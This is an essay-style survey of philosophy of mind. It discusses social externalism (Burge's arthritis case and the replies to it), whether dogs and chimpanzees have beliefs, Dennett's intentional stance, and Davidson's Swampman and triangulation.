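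But people can have concepts they only partly understand without deferring to anybody. Greenberg (2007), in *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought*, gives the example of Newton, who had many correct thoughts about the limits of mathematical series even though his attempts to explain what a limit is were confused. Nobody alive understood limits better. Someone who mastered a concept at school and has since forgotten part of it without noticing won't defer to others either. Greenberg calls deference "a red herring" and argues that even when someone like Bert does defer, his deference doesn't explain how he has the concept.

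These examples show that people can sometimes think with a concept they haven't mastered without deferring to others. Deference still matters in Bert's case, though. Something has to make his community's standard for "arthritis", rather than his own, determine whether his belief is true, and the way he accepts correction is the best evidence we have that the community's standard applies.

### A practice as the external item

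Bert and Twert both have arthritis in their joints, so they have both interacted with the disease as closely as anyone can. If only Bert has beliefs about arthritis, neither the existence of the disease nor contact with it can be the reason. To apply McGinn's two theses, we have to let the external item X be a practice, that of using some word for arthritis and nothing else. (Only his later reformulation allows this, since a practice involves other people's mental states.)

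Burge allows two versions of Twert's situation. In one, nobody has singled out arthritis as a family of diseases. In the other, some people have, but under a different name that laypeople seldom use and Twert doesn't know.

| | Bert | Twert, where nobody singles out arthritis | Twert, where specialists have another name for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has interacted with the disease | Yes | Yes | Yes |
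| The practice exists in his world | Yes | No | Yes |
| He takes part in the practice | Yes | No | No |
| Has beliefs about arthritis | Yes | No | No |

In the version with the specialists, the practice may exist in a hospital near Twert, but he still has no beliefs about arthritis, because none of his words connects him to it. So the existence of the practice isn't enough to explain the difference between the two men. As with water on Twin Earth, the explanation has to be interaction, in this case with other speakers.

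Burge's case supports only the narrower claim that people who depend on others for a concept need to be connected to others who have it. It doesn't establish the strong thesis about arthritis as a general claim, because the first person to single out the disease must have been able to think about it before any practice of naming it existed. The weak thesis fails for the same reason if X is the practice.

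### Does the patient have his own concept?

In *All The Difference in the World*, Crane (1991) rejects the verdict about Bert. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary, Crane argues that Bert has the same dispositions in both situations, so there is no reason to credit him with different concepts. In both, he lacks the concept of arthritis and has the concept of tharthritis. If so, Bert's belief about his thigh is true, and he is mistaken only about what other people call his ailment.

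Wikforss explains in *Social Externalism and Non-Empirical Errors* that Davidson took a similar line. Davidson imagined believing that only calcium deposits could cause arthritis, while a man called Arthur knew better. Both say, "Carl has arthritis." Davidson argued that it would be misleading to report that they both believe Carl has arthritis without mentioning his own odd view, and concluded that the two men have different thoughts.

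But a report can be misleading without being false. Wikforss, who opposes Burge's conclusion, points out a problem with following Davidson. People often disagree about the causes and symptoms of diseases. If every such disagreement gave them different concepts, they would be talking about different things and wouldn't actually disagree. Bert and his doctor certainly seem to disagree about whether arthritis can occur in a thigh.

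Burge replied, in a remark Loeffler quotes, that reinterpreting people's words in this way would "proliferate terminology without evident theoretical reward". *Incorrect understanding and concept possession* (2004) finds this reply unconvincing and offers a better one. Bert takes his understanding of arthritis to be partial, so no alternative concept matches it. Tharthritis would match only if Bert regarded his idea of the disease as complete, but then he would not have listened to the doctor.

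Crane could answer that Twert is as willing as Bert to be corrected. *Mental Content Externalism and Social Understanding* argues that Burge must accept that the two patients express the same concept if they would defer to the same understanding. In one sense they would, since Twert would give up his view just as Bert does if he met Bert's doctor. But each man is disposed to defer to the experts in his own community, and those experts are different. An externalist can grant that the dispositions are the same and say that the concept also depends on whose usage each man defers to. To rule this out, Crane needs the premise that dispositions alone determine concepts, which Burge denies.

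Other internalists object that no rational man could believe that an inflammation of the joints is in his thigh. Frances (2016), in *The Dual Concepts Objection to Content Externalism*, argues that objections from premises about concepts and rationality are flawed beyond repair. This one also has a simple answer, which is that Bert is uninformed rather than irrational, because he doesn't know that arthritis is confined to the joints.

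### Is it a mistake about meaning?

The Stanford Encyclopedia groups Wikforss with Crane, but the objection in *Social Externalism and Non-Empirical Errors* is different from Crane's. Wikforss agrees that Bert has the ordinary concept of arthritis and is wrong about his thigh. But Wikforss holds that Bert is entitled to the concept because he uses the word correctly most of the time, not because he relies on experts. Wikforss disputes the claim that Twert has a different concept.

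Burge said that an ordinary empirical error would not be enough for his argument. Suppose that doctors in Twert's community have discovered that the virus behind inflamed joints also inflames ligaments. They would then have a better theory of arthritis than Bert's doctor does, and "arthritis" would mean the same in both places. To rule out this possibility, Burge has to treat "arthritis affects only the joints" as more than a well-supported medical opinion. He called Bert's error conceptual in the modest sense that one would check it in a dictionary rather than a laboratory. Wikforss replies that dictionaries change when theories do, so a different dictionary entry doesn't prove a different meaning.

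Sawyer answers that this confuses what Bert's community can know with what Burge has stipulated. People in Bert's position might be unable to tell whether he or their theory is wrong. But in Burge's story "arthritis" correctly applies only to joints, and surely some cases are like that. Wikforss anticipates this reply and objects that Burge can't both stipulate what "arthritis" means and rely on our intuitions about English.

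The objection works well against the choice of a disease, since medical research often changes how doctors classify diseases, but less well against other words. Suppose someone thinks that a fortnight lasts ten days, and imagine a community in which "fortnight" does mean ten days. No discovery about fortnights could show that one community had the better theory of them. Yet the person knows that a fortnight is longer than a week and shorter than a month, and we would naturally say she falsely believes that her ten-day holiday lasted a fortnight. Sakai, in *Incomplete Understanding Without Analyticity*, looks for a more general solution in prototype semantics, which ties words to typical examples and so can explain incomplete understanding without strict definitions.

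Burge also gave an argument in 1986 that doesn't involve misunderstanding. A man who uses "sofa" correctly begins to suspect that sofas are really works of art or religious objects, and he proposes sensible tests, but he is wrong. In a second situation, the man is the same inside, but the things around him that look like sofas really are works of art or religious objects, and most would collapse if anyone sat on them. His doubts are correct in that situation, and they are about something other than sofas. Sawyer concludes that externalism doesn't depend on conceptual errors, because what a concept refers to partly determines which concept it is.

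This saves externalism but gives less support to the idea that a community's use of words makes the difference, because the objects differ too. Sawyer allows that one might properly call the result a broad *physical* externalism. Burge wrote in 1986 that social practice often does not ultimately determine what people think. The fortnight example is closer to his original claim, since only the use of a word varies.

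### Reports of belief and explanations of action

Even people who accept Burge's verdict have worried about its consequences for psychology. Bert acts on his own understanding of arthritis, mistakes included. But "believes that he has arthritis in his joints" is equally true of a patient who understands the disease perfectly, so it doesn't capture what is peculiar about Bert's understanding. Bert and Twert also move their bodies in the same way despite their different beliefs. It can therefore seem that beliefs, as we report them, don't cause anything.

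Brian Loar argued in 1988 that psychological explanation doesn't classify beliefs by their that-clauses. Suppose Bert learns the French word "arthrite" without realizing that it means arthritis. He might think that arthritis and arthrite are different conditions, believe that he has both in his ankle, and take pills for only one. "Bert believes that he has arthritis in his ankle" correctly reports either belief, although the two lead him to do different things. Loar accepts Burge's account of how we understand such reports, as Loeffler notes, but argues that they don't capture the content that explains what Bert does.

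The example shows that the same that-clause can report two beliefs with different effects. Burge's argument relies on the converse, that when different that-clauses are true of Bert and Twert, their beliefs differ in content. Loar can deny this only by counting as content just what the two men share. Burge would then still be right about ordinary reports, as with Fodor's narrow content. McKinsey also grants that Burge's reports look true. He denies that they show all belief content to be socially dependent, but externalism requires only that some of it is.

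Burge denies that the troubling consequence follows. He thinks beliefs can depend on a community for their content and still cause behavior, as his comparison with the heart suggests.

### Brandom's two perspectives

Robert Brandom's theory of belief reports seems to remove the worry while keeping Burge's externalism. Brandom holds that the meaning of a word depends partly on which inferences it licenses. If water is H2O, anyone who says that water quenches thirst is committed to saying that H2O does, whether they know it or not. How a person *understands* a word depends on which inferences that person accepts. Since everybody's understanding is a little different, people who talk to each other have to keep track of what each of them would infer, which Brandom calls scorekeeping.

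As Loeffler presents the theory, *de re* and *de dicto* reports express different parts of the score. In "Bert believes *of arthritis* that it is in his joints", the speaker uses "arthritis" as the speaker understands it. In "Bert believes *that arthritis is in his joints*", a listener who knows about Bert should take the word as Bert understands it, as a name for something that can strike joints and thighs. Both reports ascribe the same belief with the same content, but present it from different perspectives. That content depends on the public rules for the word.

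Burge's conclusion then holds, because Bert and Twert are subject to different public rules. But the *de dicto* report also shows Bert's own understanding, which is what causes him to act. The theory also doesn't add terminology, since the same word occurs in both reports.

Loeffler thinks that someone who adopts only Brandom's account of belief reports can give this answer, but Brandom himself can't. If the account described how we actually understand such reports, philosophers reading about Bert would have found it obvious that the that-clause conveys his mistaken understanding, and they would not have worried about psychological explanation. But nearly all of them, including most of Burge's critics, take "arthritis" in the report to mean what they themselves mean by it. Brandom can't reply that they are confused about their own practice, because he holds that speakers are responsible for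 how they keep score and so must have access to it. He also can't offer the account as advice about how to understand reports in future, because it is supposed to explain how people manage to communicate now.

Ordinary people's verdicts on Twin Earth vary a lot, so agreement among philosophers is not the strongest evidence. Loeffler's other argument is better. Suppose you have never met Arsky, and someone who knows him well tells you, "Arsky believes that Bert has arthritis." You learn what Arsky thinks about Bert, but nothing about how Arsky understands "arthritis". To tell you that, the speaker has to add something like "Arsky thinks that arthritis can affect the thigh", and "arthritis" can have its usual meaning in that report. So belief reports don't do what Brandom's theory needs them to do.

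### Two reports of one belief

Before the doctor corrects Bert, we could report Bert's belief using "arthritis" as the doctor understands it or as Bert does. Since both men use the same word, a report that follows Bert's understanding has to spell out what he takes it to mean.

- **The doctor's terms:** "Bert believes that he has arthritis in his thigh."
- **Bert's terms:** "Bert believes that he has an ailment in his thigh that can strike joints and thighs alike, and that it is called 'arthritis'."

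| | In the doctor's terms | In Bert's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Is what Bert believes true? | No | The part about the ailment may be, but not the part about its name |
| Does the doctor's reply contradict it? | Yes | Only the part about the name |
| Does it show why he thinks his thigh could be affected? | Not by itself | Yes |
| Is the same report true of Twert? | No | Yes |

The report in the doctor's terms makes better sense of the conversation. Bert gives up his diagnosis and asks what might be wrong with his thigh, rather than asking for the right name for what he has. The report also doesn't require him to have been thinking about words, and a person can fear a disease without thinking about its name. The word "arthritis" does more here than pick out a disease. If we replaced it with "an inflammation of the joints", the report would be false, because Bert never believed that he had an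 inflammation of the joints in his thigh.

The report in Bert's terms better explains how an intelligent man came to hold such a view. It also comes close to stating what Bert and Twert have in common, although the meanings of "joints" and "ailment" may also depend on a community. But it would mislead the doctor by suggesting that Bert was mainly confused about vocabulary.

Bert's wife could tell the doctor, "He thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. He doesn't realize you only get it in your joints." She could say both things without any special reading of the that-clause.

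## The dog at the foot of the tree: beliefs without language

In 1972 the philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog chasing a neighbor's cat. The cat runs at an oak, swerves at the last moment and disappears up a maple. The dog doesn't see the swerve, so he rears up against the oak, paws at the trunk and barks into the branches. Malcolm thought that anyone watching from a window would say, "He thinks that the cat went up that oak tree," and would almost surely be right.

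The dog meets both of McGinn's conditions for thinking about cats and trees, since both exist in his world and he has encountered many of them. If he has no belief about the cat, the reason can't be something missing from his surroundings. Donald Davidson argued that a creature without language can't believe anything. Stephen Stich raised a different problem, which is that even if a dog has beliefs, we can't use that-clauses to specify what they are.

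### Davidson's argument from surprise

Davidson, in *Rational Animals* (1982), does not claim that thinking is silent speech, or that each thought needs a sentence to express it. He claims that a creature with no language has no thoughts at all. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A belief has its content only because of its place among many other beliefs, so anyone with one belief has a large stock of them.
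2. Anyone with such a stock of beliefs can be surprised.
3. A person who is surprised comes to believe, among other things, that an earlier belief was false, and this takes the concept of belief.
4. The concept of belief includes the contrast between what somebody believes and what is so, and therefore the concept of objective truth.
5. Only a creature that communicates in language can have the concept of objective truth.
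6. So a creature without language has no beliefs.

In support of line 1, Davidson says that the dog could hardly take something for a tree without general beliefs about trees, for instance that they grow, need water and can burn. There is no fixed list of beliefs the dog must have, but without a good many of this kind, nothing would make its belief a belief about trees. Davidson admits that this suggests only that there probably can't be *much* thought without language, so he needs the other lines to rule out thought altogether.

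Davidson's example of surprise is a man who believes he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. To be surprised, the man must not only stop believing that the coin is there but also notice the contrast between what he believed before and what he believes now.

Davidson himself pointed out the gap at line 5. He wrote that he did not know how to show that language is the only route to the idea of objective truth, though he couldn't think of another. The argument depends just as much on line 2, which is no better supported.

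Suppose the dog hears the cat in the maple and runs over there. His belief has changed, but he needs no belief about beliefs to make that change. *Nonverbal Rationality?*, a study of children, dogs and pigs, calls this unreflective revision. Someone who finds no apples in the cupboard stops believing that there are apples in it, and needn't consider why. Davidson's account of the coin allows for such a change of mind, and he gives no reason why a creature that can change its mind only in this way would have no beliefs.

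Adina Roskies makes a similar objection in a passage quoted in *Roskies' reconstruction of Davidson*. She says that thinking of oneself as a believer may matter for a rich kind of rationality, but that there is no clear argument that it is part of having beliefs. In *Davidson's Master Argument*, Roskies also considers a more modest version that requires only the concept of objective truth. This version avoids the claims about surprise, but a belief can be false even if the believer has no concept of falsehood, just as a map can be wrong without containing any notion of error.

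Malcolm held that the dog believes the cat went up the oak but doesn't *have the thought* that it did, because having the thought requires being aware of one's own awareness. Davidson replied that even believing requires the concept of a thought, which is the point in dispute.

Roger Fellows, in *Animal Belief* (2000), finds Davidson's argument inadequate but defends its conclusion. He holds that a believer must be able to distinguish a change in belief from a change in the world, and that this requires language. But when the dog finds no cat in the oak, he can look elsewhere without settling whether the cat has moved or was never there, as people often do when looking for lost keys.

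### Chimpanzees that change their minds

Recent experiments test how much of this reflection an animal can manage without words. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) gave chimpanzees conflicting evidence about where a reward was. Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds* reports five experiments, with groups of 15 to 23 animals at a sanctuary in Uganda. In the first, seeing the food in a container was strong evidence and hearing it rattle was weak evidence.

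*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract, reports two experiments with 15 chimpanzees. Each animal received evidence for one of two locations and chose between them, then received evidence for the other location and chose again. The chimpanzees switched significantly more often when the weak evidence came first than when the strong evidence did (p < .001 in both experiments).

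This result alone doesn't show that they considered their reasons, because each cue might simply attract the animal to a location, with the stronger attraction winning. A further experiment, with 22 chimpanzees, removed the support for the first choice without adding any for the alternative. An animal saw what looked like food through blurry glass and chose that location. The experimenter then revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it or a transparent screen. In the sound version, the animal heard a rattle, and the experimenter revealed either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which could not. The chimpanzees switched more often after seeing the picture or the stone (p < .001), and the effect did not differ detectably between sight and sound.

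Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees evaluate evidence reflectively. A skeptic could still say that the stone merely made one container less attractive. But the skeptic would then have to explain why the stone and the leaf had different effects, and the obvious difference between them is that only the stone explains the rattle.

Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, tested more directly whether chimpanzees recognize the possibility of error. A chimpanzee chose one of two cups and could then exchange its choice for a smaller but certain reward. Chimpanzees accepted the exchange more often when they had not seen where the food went. We would expect this if the chimpanzee treats its choice as a guess. But it could also be representing only that the food might be in either cup, which is a thought about cups rather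 than about beliefs.

Those who have language don't always do this kind of checking, and some animals do it without language. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* describes an experiment by O'Madagain and colleagues in which participants looked through the windows of two boxes and chose the larger reward. Lenses then made the rewards look different from another side. Apes and five-year-old children peeked in from the top before making a final choice, but three-year-olds did not, although they can talk. When a partner pointed to the other box, however, children of both ages tended to check again, while chimpanzees ignored the disagreement.

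The 2026 abstract reports a more favorable social result. Its 22 chimpanzees revised their choices more often when they had no evidence and a competitor had strong evidence than when the situation was reversed (p = .043). Because this comparison changes both the chimpanzee's own evidence and the competitor's, it only weakly supports the claim that chimpanzees take account of what others know.

Results for chimpanzees don't automatically extend to Malcolm's dog. *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence* describes a study by Blakey and colleagues in which two-year-olds, dogs and pigs saw two informants, one who always indicated the right screen and one who was right half the time. When the informants later used a new action, neither the children nor the animals trusted the unreliable one less. If belief required the ability to adjust trust in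 this way, two-year-olds would have no beliefs either, yet many can already ask for a biscuit they believe is in the tin.

### Putting the dog's belief into words

Even someone who grants that the dog has beliefs may struggle to say what they are. Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, describes a dog called Fido who watches his master bury a meaty bone in the yard, then goes out and paws at the spot. Stich first gives the case for attributing beliefs to Fido. We explain people's actions by their beliefs and desires, as when a man who saw his wife put beer in the refrigerator goes there because he wants one. The same kind of explanation accounts for Fido's digging, and since humans and dogs are closely related, it would be remarkable if it were right for humans and useless for dogs. Hume had already argued by analogy from animal behavior to animal thought, as the Internet Encyclopedia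 of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* explains.

Stich then asks whether Fido believes that there is a meaty bone in the yard. Fido knows nothing about what bones are for or where they come from. He would ignore the collarbone of a blue whale, and a plastic bone with the right flavoring would fool him. Nobody could explain the difference to him. We wouldn't say that a person so hopelessly ignorant had beliefs about bones, so we shouldn't say it of Fido. The same goes for Malcolm's dog, who knows as little about the nature of cats and trees.

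Part of this argument should not persuade an externalist. Oscar couldn't tell water from XYZ in 1750, but he still had beliefs about water. So the fact that a plastic bone fools Fido doesn't show that he has no beliefs about bones. But Oscar could have learned the difference, and he treated "water" as the name of a kind of stuff whose nature he might not know. Fido shows no sign of treating bones this way, so it is less clear that contact with real bones would give him a concept that excludes plastic ones.

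David Armstrong thought that more research into how dogs classify things, perhaps generations of it, would let us state what they believe. Stich replies that even complete success wouldn't help. If psychologists discovered every property of shape, smell and texture that makes Fido respond to something as a bone, "Fido believes that there is a bone in front of him" would still credit him with our concept of a bone. Listing the properties instead would be worse, since it would credit him with knowledge of geometry and organic chemistry. In Stich's view, we can state the content of a belief only if the believer has a network of related beliefs largely like our own. Davidson also requires a network, but he stresses that most of the beliefs in it must be true, while Stich stresses that they must agree with ours.

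Stich concluded that our ordinary concept of belief doesn't settle whether animals have beliefs, though Starzak and Newen's *How to ascribe beliefs to animals* lists him among those who deny that they do. A scientist of the distant future may hold a theory so foreign to us that we have no words for it, and surely that scientist has beliefs, so the lack of a that-clause to express a state's content can't by itself show that the state isn't a belief. Stich thinks our concept combines two features, a certain role in producing behavior and a content we can express, and a dog's states have only the first. He ends by adapting a remark of his young son's, that animals have beliefs a little bit, and a little bit they don't.

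Stich accepts the awkward consequence that if we can't say what a belief's content is, we have no obvious way to call it true or false. Yet Malcolm's dog is plainly wrong about something, since the cat is in the maple.

### A report fixed by the cat and the tree

A *de re* report seems able to capture the dog's mistake. We can say that the dog believes *of* the cat and *of* the oak that the first went up the second. His relation to the cat and the oak determines which things the report is about, however he thinks of them. The cat did not go up the oak, so the dog is wrong.

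The *de re* reading also resolves a puzzle of Davidson's. If the oak is the oldest tree in sight, does the dog believe that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? Davidson finds the question hard to make sense of, and suspects that we can't distinguish the different beliefs the dog might have. On the *de re* reading we don't need to, because we can report the dog's belief using any phrase that picks out the oak.

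Davidson answers that a *de re* report still implies that the believer could somehow pick the object out, and he asks what description would suit a dog. But the dog picks out the oak by running to it and pawing at it. The dog doesn't need to classify the oak as a tree, so it doesn't need general beliefs about trees.

The words "went up" are harder because they don't name an object that the dog has met, and a *de re* report of the usual kind leaves them to be read in our sense. Armstrong's proposal covered such words too, requiring only that the dog have some concept that applies to the same cases as ours, or nearly the same. Stich objects that English has no form of report that works like this. Suppose the people who will audit Jones's class happen to be exactly those who have seen a giant panda born in captivity. If Jones believes that the department chairman will audit the class, it doesn't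 follow that he believes the chairman has seen a giant panda born in captivity.

One could avoid the panda problem by tying the report to the relation itself, being up in something, rather than to the list of cases where it holds. Which relation guides the dog would then be an open question. If he barked just as eagerly at a cat on a high shelf, "above and out of reach" might be closer than "up in the branches". Research on dogs could answer this question, though perhaps never down to a single phrase. The *de re* answer therefore works well for the cat and the oak, but only approximately for what the dog takes the cat to have done.

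It also assumes that the dog has beliefs. A heat-seeking missile has a definite relation to the airplane it follows, and we could as easily say that the missile believes of the airplane that it is straight ahead. Davidson uses the missile to show that explaining something's behavior by its beliefs can be useful even when the explanation is false. An observer who knew nothing about missiles might have no better way to predict the missile's path than to ascribe beliefs to it, and would be justified in doing so, but would be wrong.

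### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett was much more willing to ascribe beliefs on the basis of successful prediction. His *True Believers* (1981) contrasts two views of belief ascription. Realism treats whether someone has a belief as an objective matter about what is inside them, like whether they have a virus. Interpretationism treats it as more like whether someone has style or talent, which depends on how an observer makes sense of the person.

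Dennett takes something from each position. To adopt the *intentional stance* toward a thing is to treat it as a rational agent. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes the procedure, in which we work out what the thing ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett counts anything whose behavior this strategy predicts well as a believer. The dog counts because we can use it to predict which tree he will run to and that he will leave it if the cat appears elsewhere.

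This doesn't make belief a fiction of the observer's, because talk of beliefs and desires describes patterns in human affairs that survive a great deal of physical variation. In a passage that Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces, Dennett imagines a Martian who can chart every physical movement on Earth but has no notion of belief. If a human made a simple prediction about what people will do and it came true, this would seem miraculous to the Martian. The prediction works because of those patterns. Even so, as Protevi (2016) writes in class notes on the essay, philosophers usually call Dennett an instrumentalist, to distinguish him from realists and from eliminativists, who deny that there are any beliefs.

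The limiting case is a thermostat. We can say that it closed the switch because it wanted the room to be at 65 degrees and believed that the room was colder. Dennett is willing to grant it a handful of beliefs. But so simple a device has nothing that ties its states to rooms and heating in particular, since the same mechanism could control something quite different. Dennett suggests that as a device gains more ways of sensing and acting, fewer environments fit its states, and it becomes clearer what those states are about. Here, too, content depends on connections with the world, though the dependence is a matter of degree.

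Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a stricter test, the unity condition. One mechanism explains everything the thermostat does, so talk of its beliefs adds nothing. An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to various sights, sounds and smells. No single chemical or mechanical explanation covers just those cases, but they are united by the fact that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. This test gives a reason to exclude the thermostat and the simple missile that doesn't depend on whether either can speak. The dog passes if his response to the oak is part of a similarly varied pattern of pursuing cats, as it seems to be.

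Neither the intentional stance nor the unity condition picks out a single that-clause for the dog's belief. "The cat went up the oak" and "the animal I was chasing is above me" may predict the same barking. Dennett doesn't see this as an objection, because he thinks there need be no further fact about which report is exactly right.

### Conditions for being a believer

These arguments suggest four conditions that don't mention language. None is enough alone, and each has a weaker and a stronger form.

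- *Integration with other states.* Davidson requires a large network of mostly true beliefs. Stich's account of the role of belief is less demanding: beliefs combine with desires and with each other to produce new ones, as when Fido infers that scratching at the door will get him to a bone.
- *Guidance of action.* The state has to help explain varied behavior that no single mechanism accounts for, as Bennett's unity condition requires. Flexible use of information about the world is likewise the first of Starzak and Newen's four criteria, according to Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *What it means when animals have beliefs* (2020).
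- *Sensitivity to evidence.* The subject gives up or keeps the belief depending on what supports it. Schleihauf and colleagues tested this by varying the strength of the evidence, and the picture of the apple tested whether chimpanzees respond when the support for a choice disappears.
- *Possibility of error.* The state can be false, as it is when Malcolm's dog barks at the oak. Davidson also requires the subject to grasp that a belief can be false, and Jones and Call's exchange of rewards is a partial test of that stronger demand.

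## Swampman and the brain in a vat: belief without the usual history

In "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987), Davidson described a creature that, unlike Malcolm's dog, talks fluently but has no past experience of cats, trees or anything else. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, and nobody can tell it from Davidson. It appears to greet his friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles.

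Davidson held that Swampman means nothing by the sounds he makes and has no thoughts. In a footnote to the essay, reprinted in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (Davidson 2001), he credits Stich with a very similar example. He adds that an accidental or artificial creature could think, but Swampman would first need time to acquire a causal history.

Some critics reject the story itself. *Why Swampman would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson* argues that the story undermines itself, because Swampman appears suddenly and in a different place from Davidson. That seems easy to repair by having him appear where Davidson stood, since the story needs only a creature with the right structure and no past.

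### The argument from causal history

Davidson says that Swampman can't recognize Davidson's friends or remember his house. This is true, but it follows from what the words mean. Nobody can remember a house they have never encountered, just as nobody can know something false. An internalist can agree and say that Swampman falsely *believes* he remembers the house. To show that he has no beliefs at all, Davidson needs his general account of content, which supports an argument like this:

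1. What a person's simplest words and thoughts are about depends on what has typically caused them in that person's past.
2. All the person's other words and thoughts get their content, directly or indirectly, through the simplest ones.
3. On his first day, Swampman has no past in which anything could have caused his words or thoughts.
4. So his simplest words and thoughts have no content, and neither do the others.

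Line 2 makes Davidson's view less demanding than strong externalism about every content. Someone may have learned about guanacos only from books, and may even call every llama she sees a guanaco. Davidson still allows that she has beliefs about guanacos, because she has related concepts such as *llama* and *animal*. But he insists that some direct contact with the world is necessary.

Buekens (1994), in *Externalism, Content, and Causal Histories*, defends the appeal to history by comparing beliefs with actions. Suppose a man tries to shoot his enemy and misses, but the noise starts a bison stampede that tramples the enemy to death. The man caused the death but didn't kill his enemy intentionally, because the death came about in the wrong way. Buekens holds that descriptions of mental states depend on causal history in the same way. The comparison supports the claim that history affects which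 description is correct. It gives less support to the claim that a creature without a history has no beliefs, since the man still did something intentionally when he fired the gun.

Line 1 also conflicts with another part of Davidson's philosophy. He approached meaning by imagining a radical interpreter, who works out a foreign language from scratch by noticing which sentences people hold true in which circumstances. He thought there was no more to meaning than a well-placed interpreter could learn. But an interpreter would find Swampman as easy to understand as Davidson, since Swampman too would say "There's the moon" when the moon was out. Ernest Lepore and Kirk Ludwig pointed out this tension. *Swampman, response-dependence, and meaning* (2012) argues that they underestimated it, because Davidson relied on two incompatible accounts of how meaning depends on people's responses to words.

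Davidson could reply that interpretation takes time, so Swampman would have a history by the end of it. But Swampman already had his dispositions to speak on the first day. Whether they are enough for meaning depends on whether a speaker only has to be interpretable or must actually have communicated with someone.

### Triangulation

In his later work, Davidson clearly chose the second option. His reason begins with a difficulty about the "typical cause" in line 1. A dog that has learned to expect food when a bell rings salivates at the sound. We say the dog is responding to the bell, but the vibrating air near its ears would have the same effect, and so would the right stimulation of its nerves. We therefore need a reason to count the bell, rather than one of these, as the typical cause.

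Davidson answered that picking out the relevant cause takes a second creature. Suppose a child is learning the word "table". The child and her teacher both respond to the table, and they also respond to each other. If we trace the causes of each one's responses outward, the two causal chains meet at the table. Davidson called this triangulation. He held that without a second creature there would be no fact about what the first was responding to, not just no way to find out. As Montminy explains, Davidson concluded that a Robinson Crusoe who had always lived alone would have no thoughts.

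Verheggen (2017), in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*, distinguishes two problems that triangulation is meant to solve. The distance problem is how far along the chain of causes to look. Davidson thought even animals could solve it together, as when two lionesses hunt a gazelle while watching each other. The aspect problem is which feature of the thing matters, since a table is also a piece of furniture, a brown surface and a lump of wood. On Verheggen's reading, solving this problem requires language. Two speakers can disagree about what is in front of them and settle the disagreement in a way that isn't simply up to either of them. That gives them the idea of objective truth, which Davidson thought every believer must have.

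Verheggen doesn't think the distance problem is real, because we can properly describe even a solitary animal as reacting to things around it. The case for a second person therefore depends on the aspect problem. According to Verheggen, a solitary person can't distinguish what *is* the same from what merely *seems* the same to her, since nothing independent of her settles it. But a solitary person can still find that the world isn't as she expected. If Crusoe eats what he takes to be a familiar berry and it makes him ill, he has some reason to think it was a different kind of berry. Verheggen could answer that Crusoe still decides what counts as the same kind of berry, but it isn't obvious that only a companion could stop him from deciding this however he likes.

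It is also unclear how adding a companion could solve the problem if neither individual has any thoughts alone, a question Ludwig raises in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*. Verheggen accepts that the account is circular, because we can describe people as agreeing on what their words mean only if we already treat them as speakers. The circularity is less damaging because the aim is to state a necessary condition for thought, not to explain how thought arises from something simpler, but the condition itself still needs support.

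Swampman can begin triangulating as soon as he meets one of Davidson's friends. A child who learns the word "table" changes her responses until they match her teacher's, but Swampman's responses match everyone else's from the start. After a month of conversation he has some of the history that Davidson requires. On Davidson's view, he has gone from making noises to talking about tables, even though he has gained no new ability to use the word "table".

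### What a weak externalist can say about the first day

On his first day, Swampman has interacted only with mud, air and whatever else he has come across, so the strong thesis rules out his having beliefs about most of the things Davidson could think about. All of those things that exist meet the weak condition, because Swampman lives in the same world as Davidson. Weak externalism therefore does not prevent him from believing, on his first morning, that aluminum is light.

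A weak externalist may therefore credit Swampman with this belief but doesn't have to, since the existence of aluminum is only a necessary condition for having it. Something else must make the belief about aluminum in particular, and Swampman's inner state can't do this. If Davidson had a double on Burge's Twin Earth, where a different metal takes the place of aluminum, Swampman would be an exact replica of both men. Both metals would exist in his universe, and he has no history with either.

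Perhaps the content of Swampman's thoughts depends on how he is disposed to respond to his surroundings. He is on Earth, so if someone handed him an aluminum saucepan, he would call it "aluminum". In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan argues that such dispositions place no limits on what Swampman is thinking about. He would appear to recognize Davidson's wife in good light, but not if she wore a clever enough disguise, and he would mistake a lookalike from Australia for her. He wouldn't recognize apples if growers replaced every variety with one that was oblong and orange. We need some idea of normal conditions to say which of these responses count.

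Millikan objects that nothing determines which conditions are normal for Swampman. The conditions normal for human beings in general are too broad a standard, because people learn to recognize different things in different circumstances. Only some people, for example, can tell beeches from elms at a distance. We could look at the circumstances in which Davidson acquired a concept, but there are no such circumstances for Swampman. This is a strong objection to crediting Swampman with beliefs about a particular woman or metal.

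The case for requiring a history is weaker for thoughts about shapes. When Swampman traces the edge of a square tile, his movements suit a square whatever his past, so by McGinn's argument from behavior the tile should look square to him. But McGinn relied on biology for the goals that make sense of such movements, and Swampman has no evolutionary past. On McGinn's own theory of content, Swampman may therefore lack thoughts that he could have under the weak thesis.

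Dennett's intentional stance fits better with the weak thesis. Ascribing Davidson's beliefs to Swampman predicts Swampman's behavior as well as ascribing them to Davidson predicted Davidson's. A weak externalist who accepts this view can say that Swampman has beliefs from the first day. Which metal those beliefs are about would then depend on where he is, or might remain unsettled for a while.

### Teleosemantics and its replies

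Swampman has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so on his first day none of his states has the kind of function that teleosemantic theories require for content. Many people find it obvious that he is thinking, and treat him as a counterexample to these theories.

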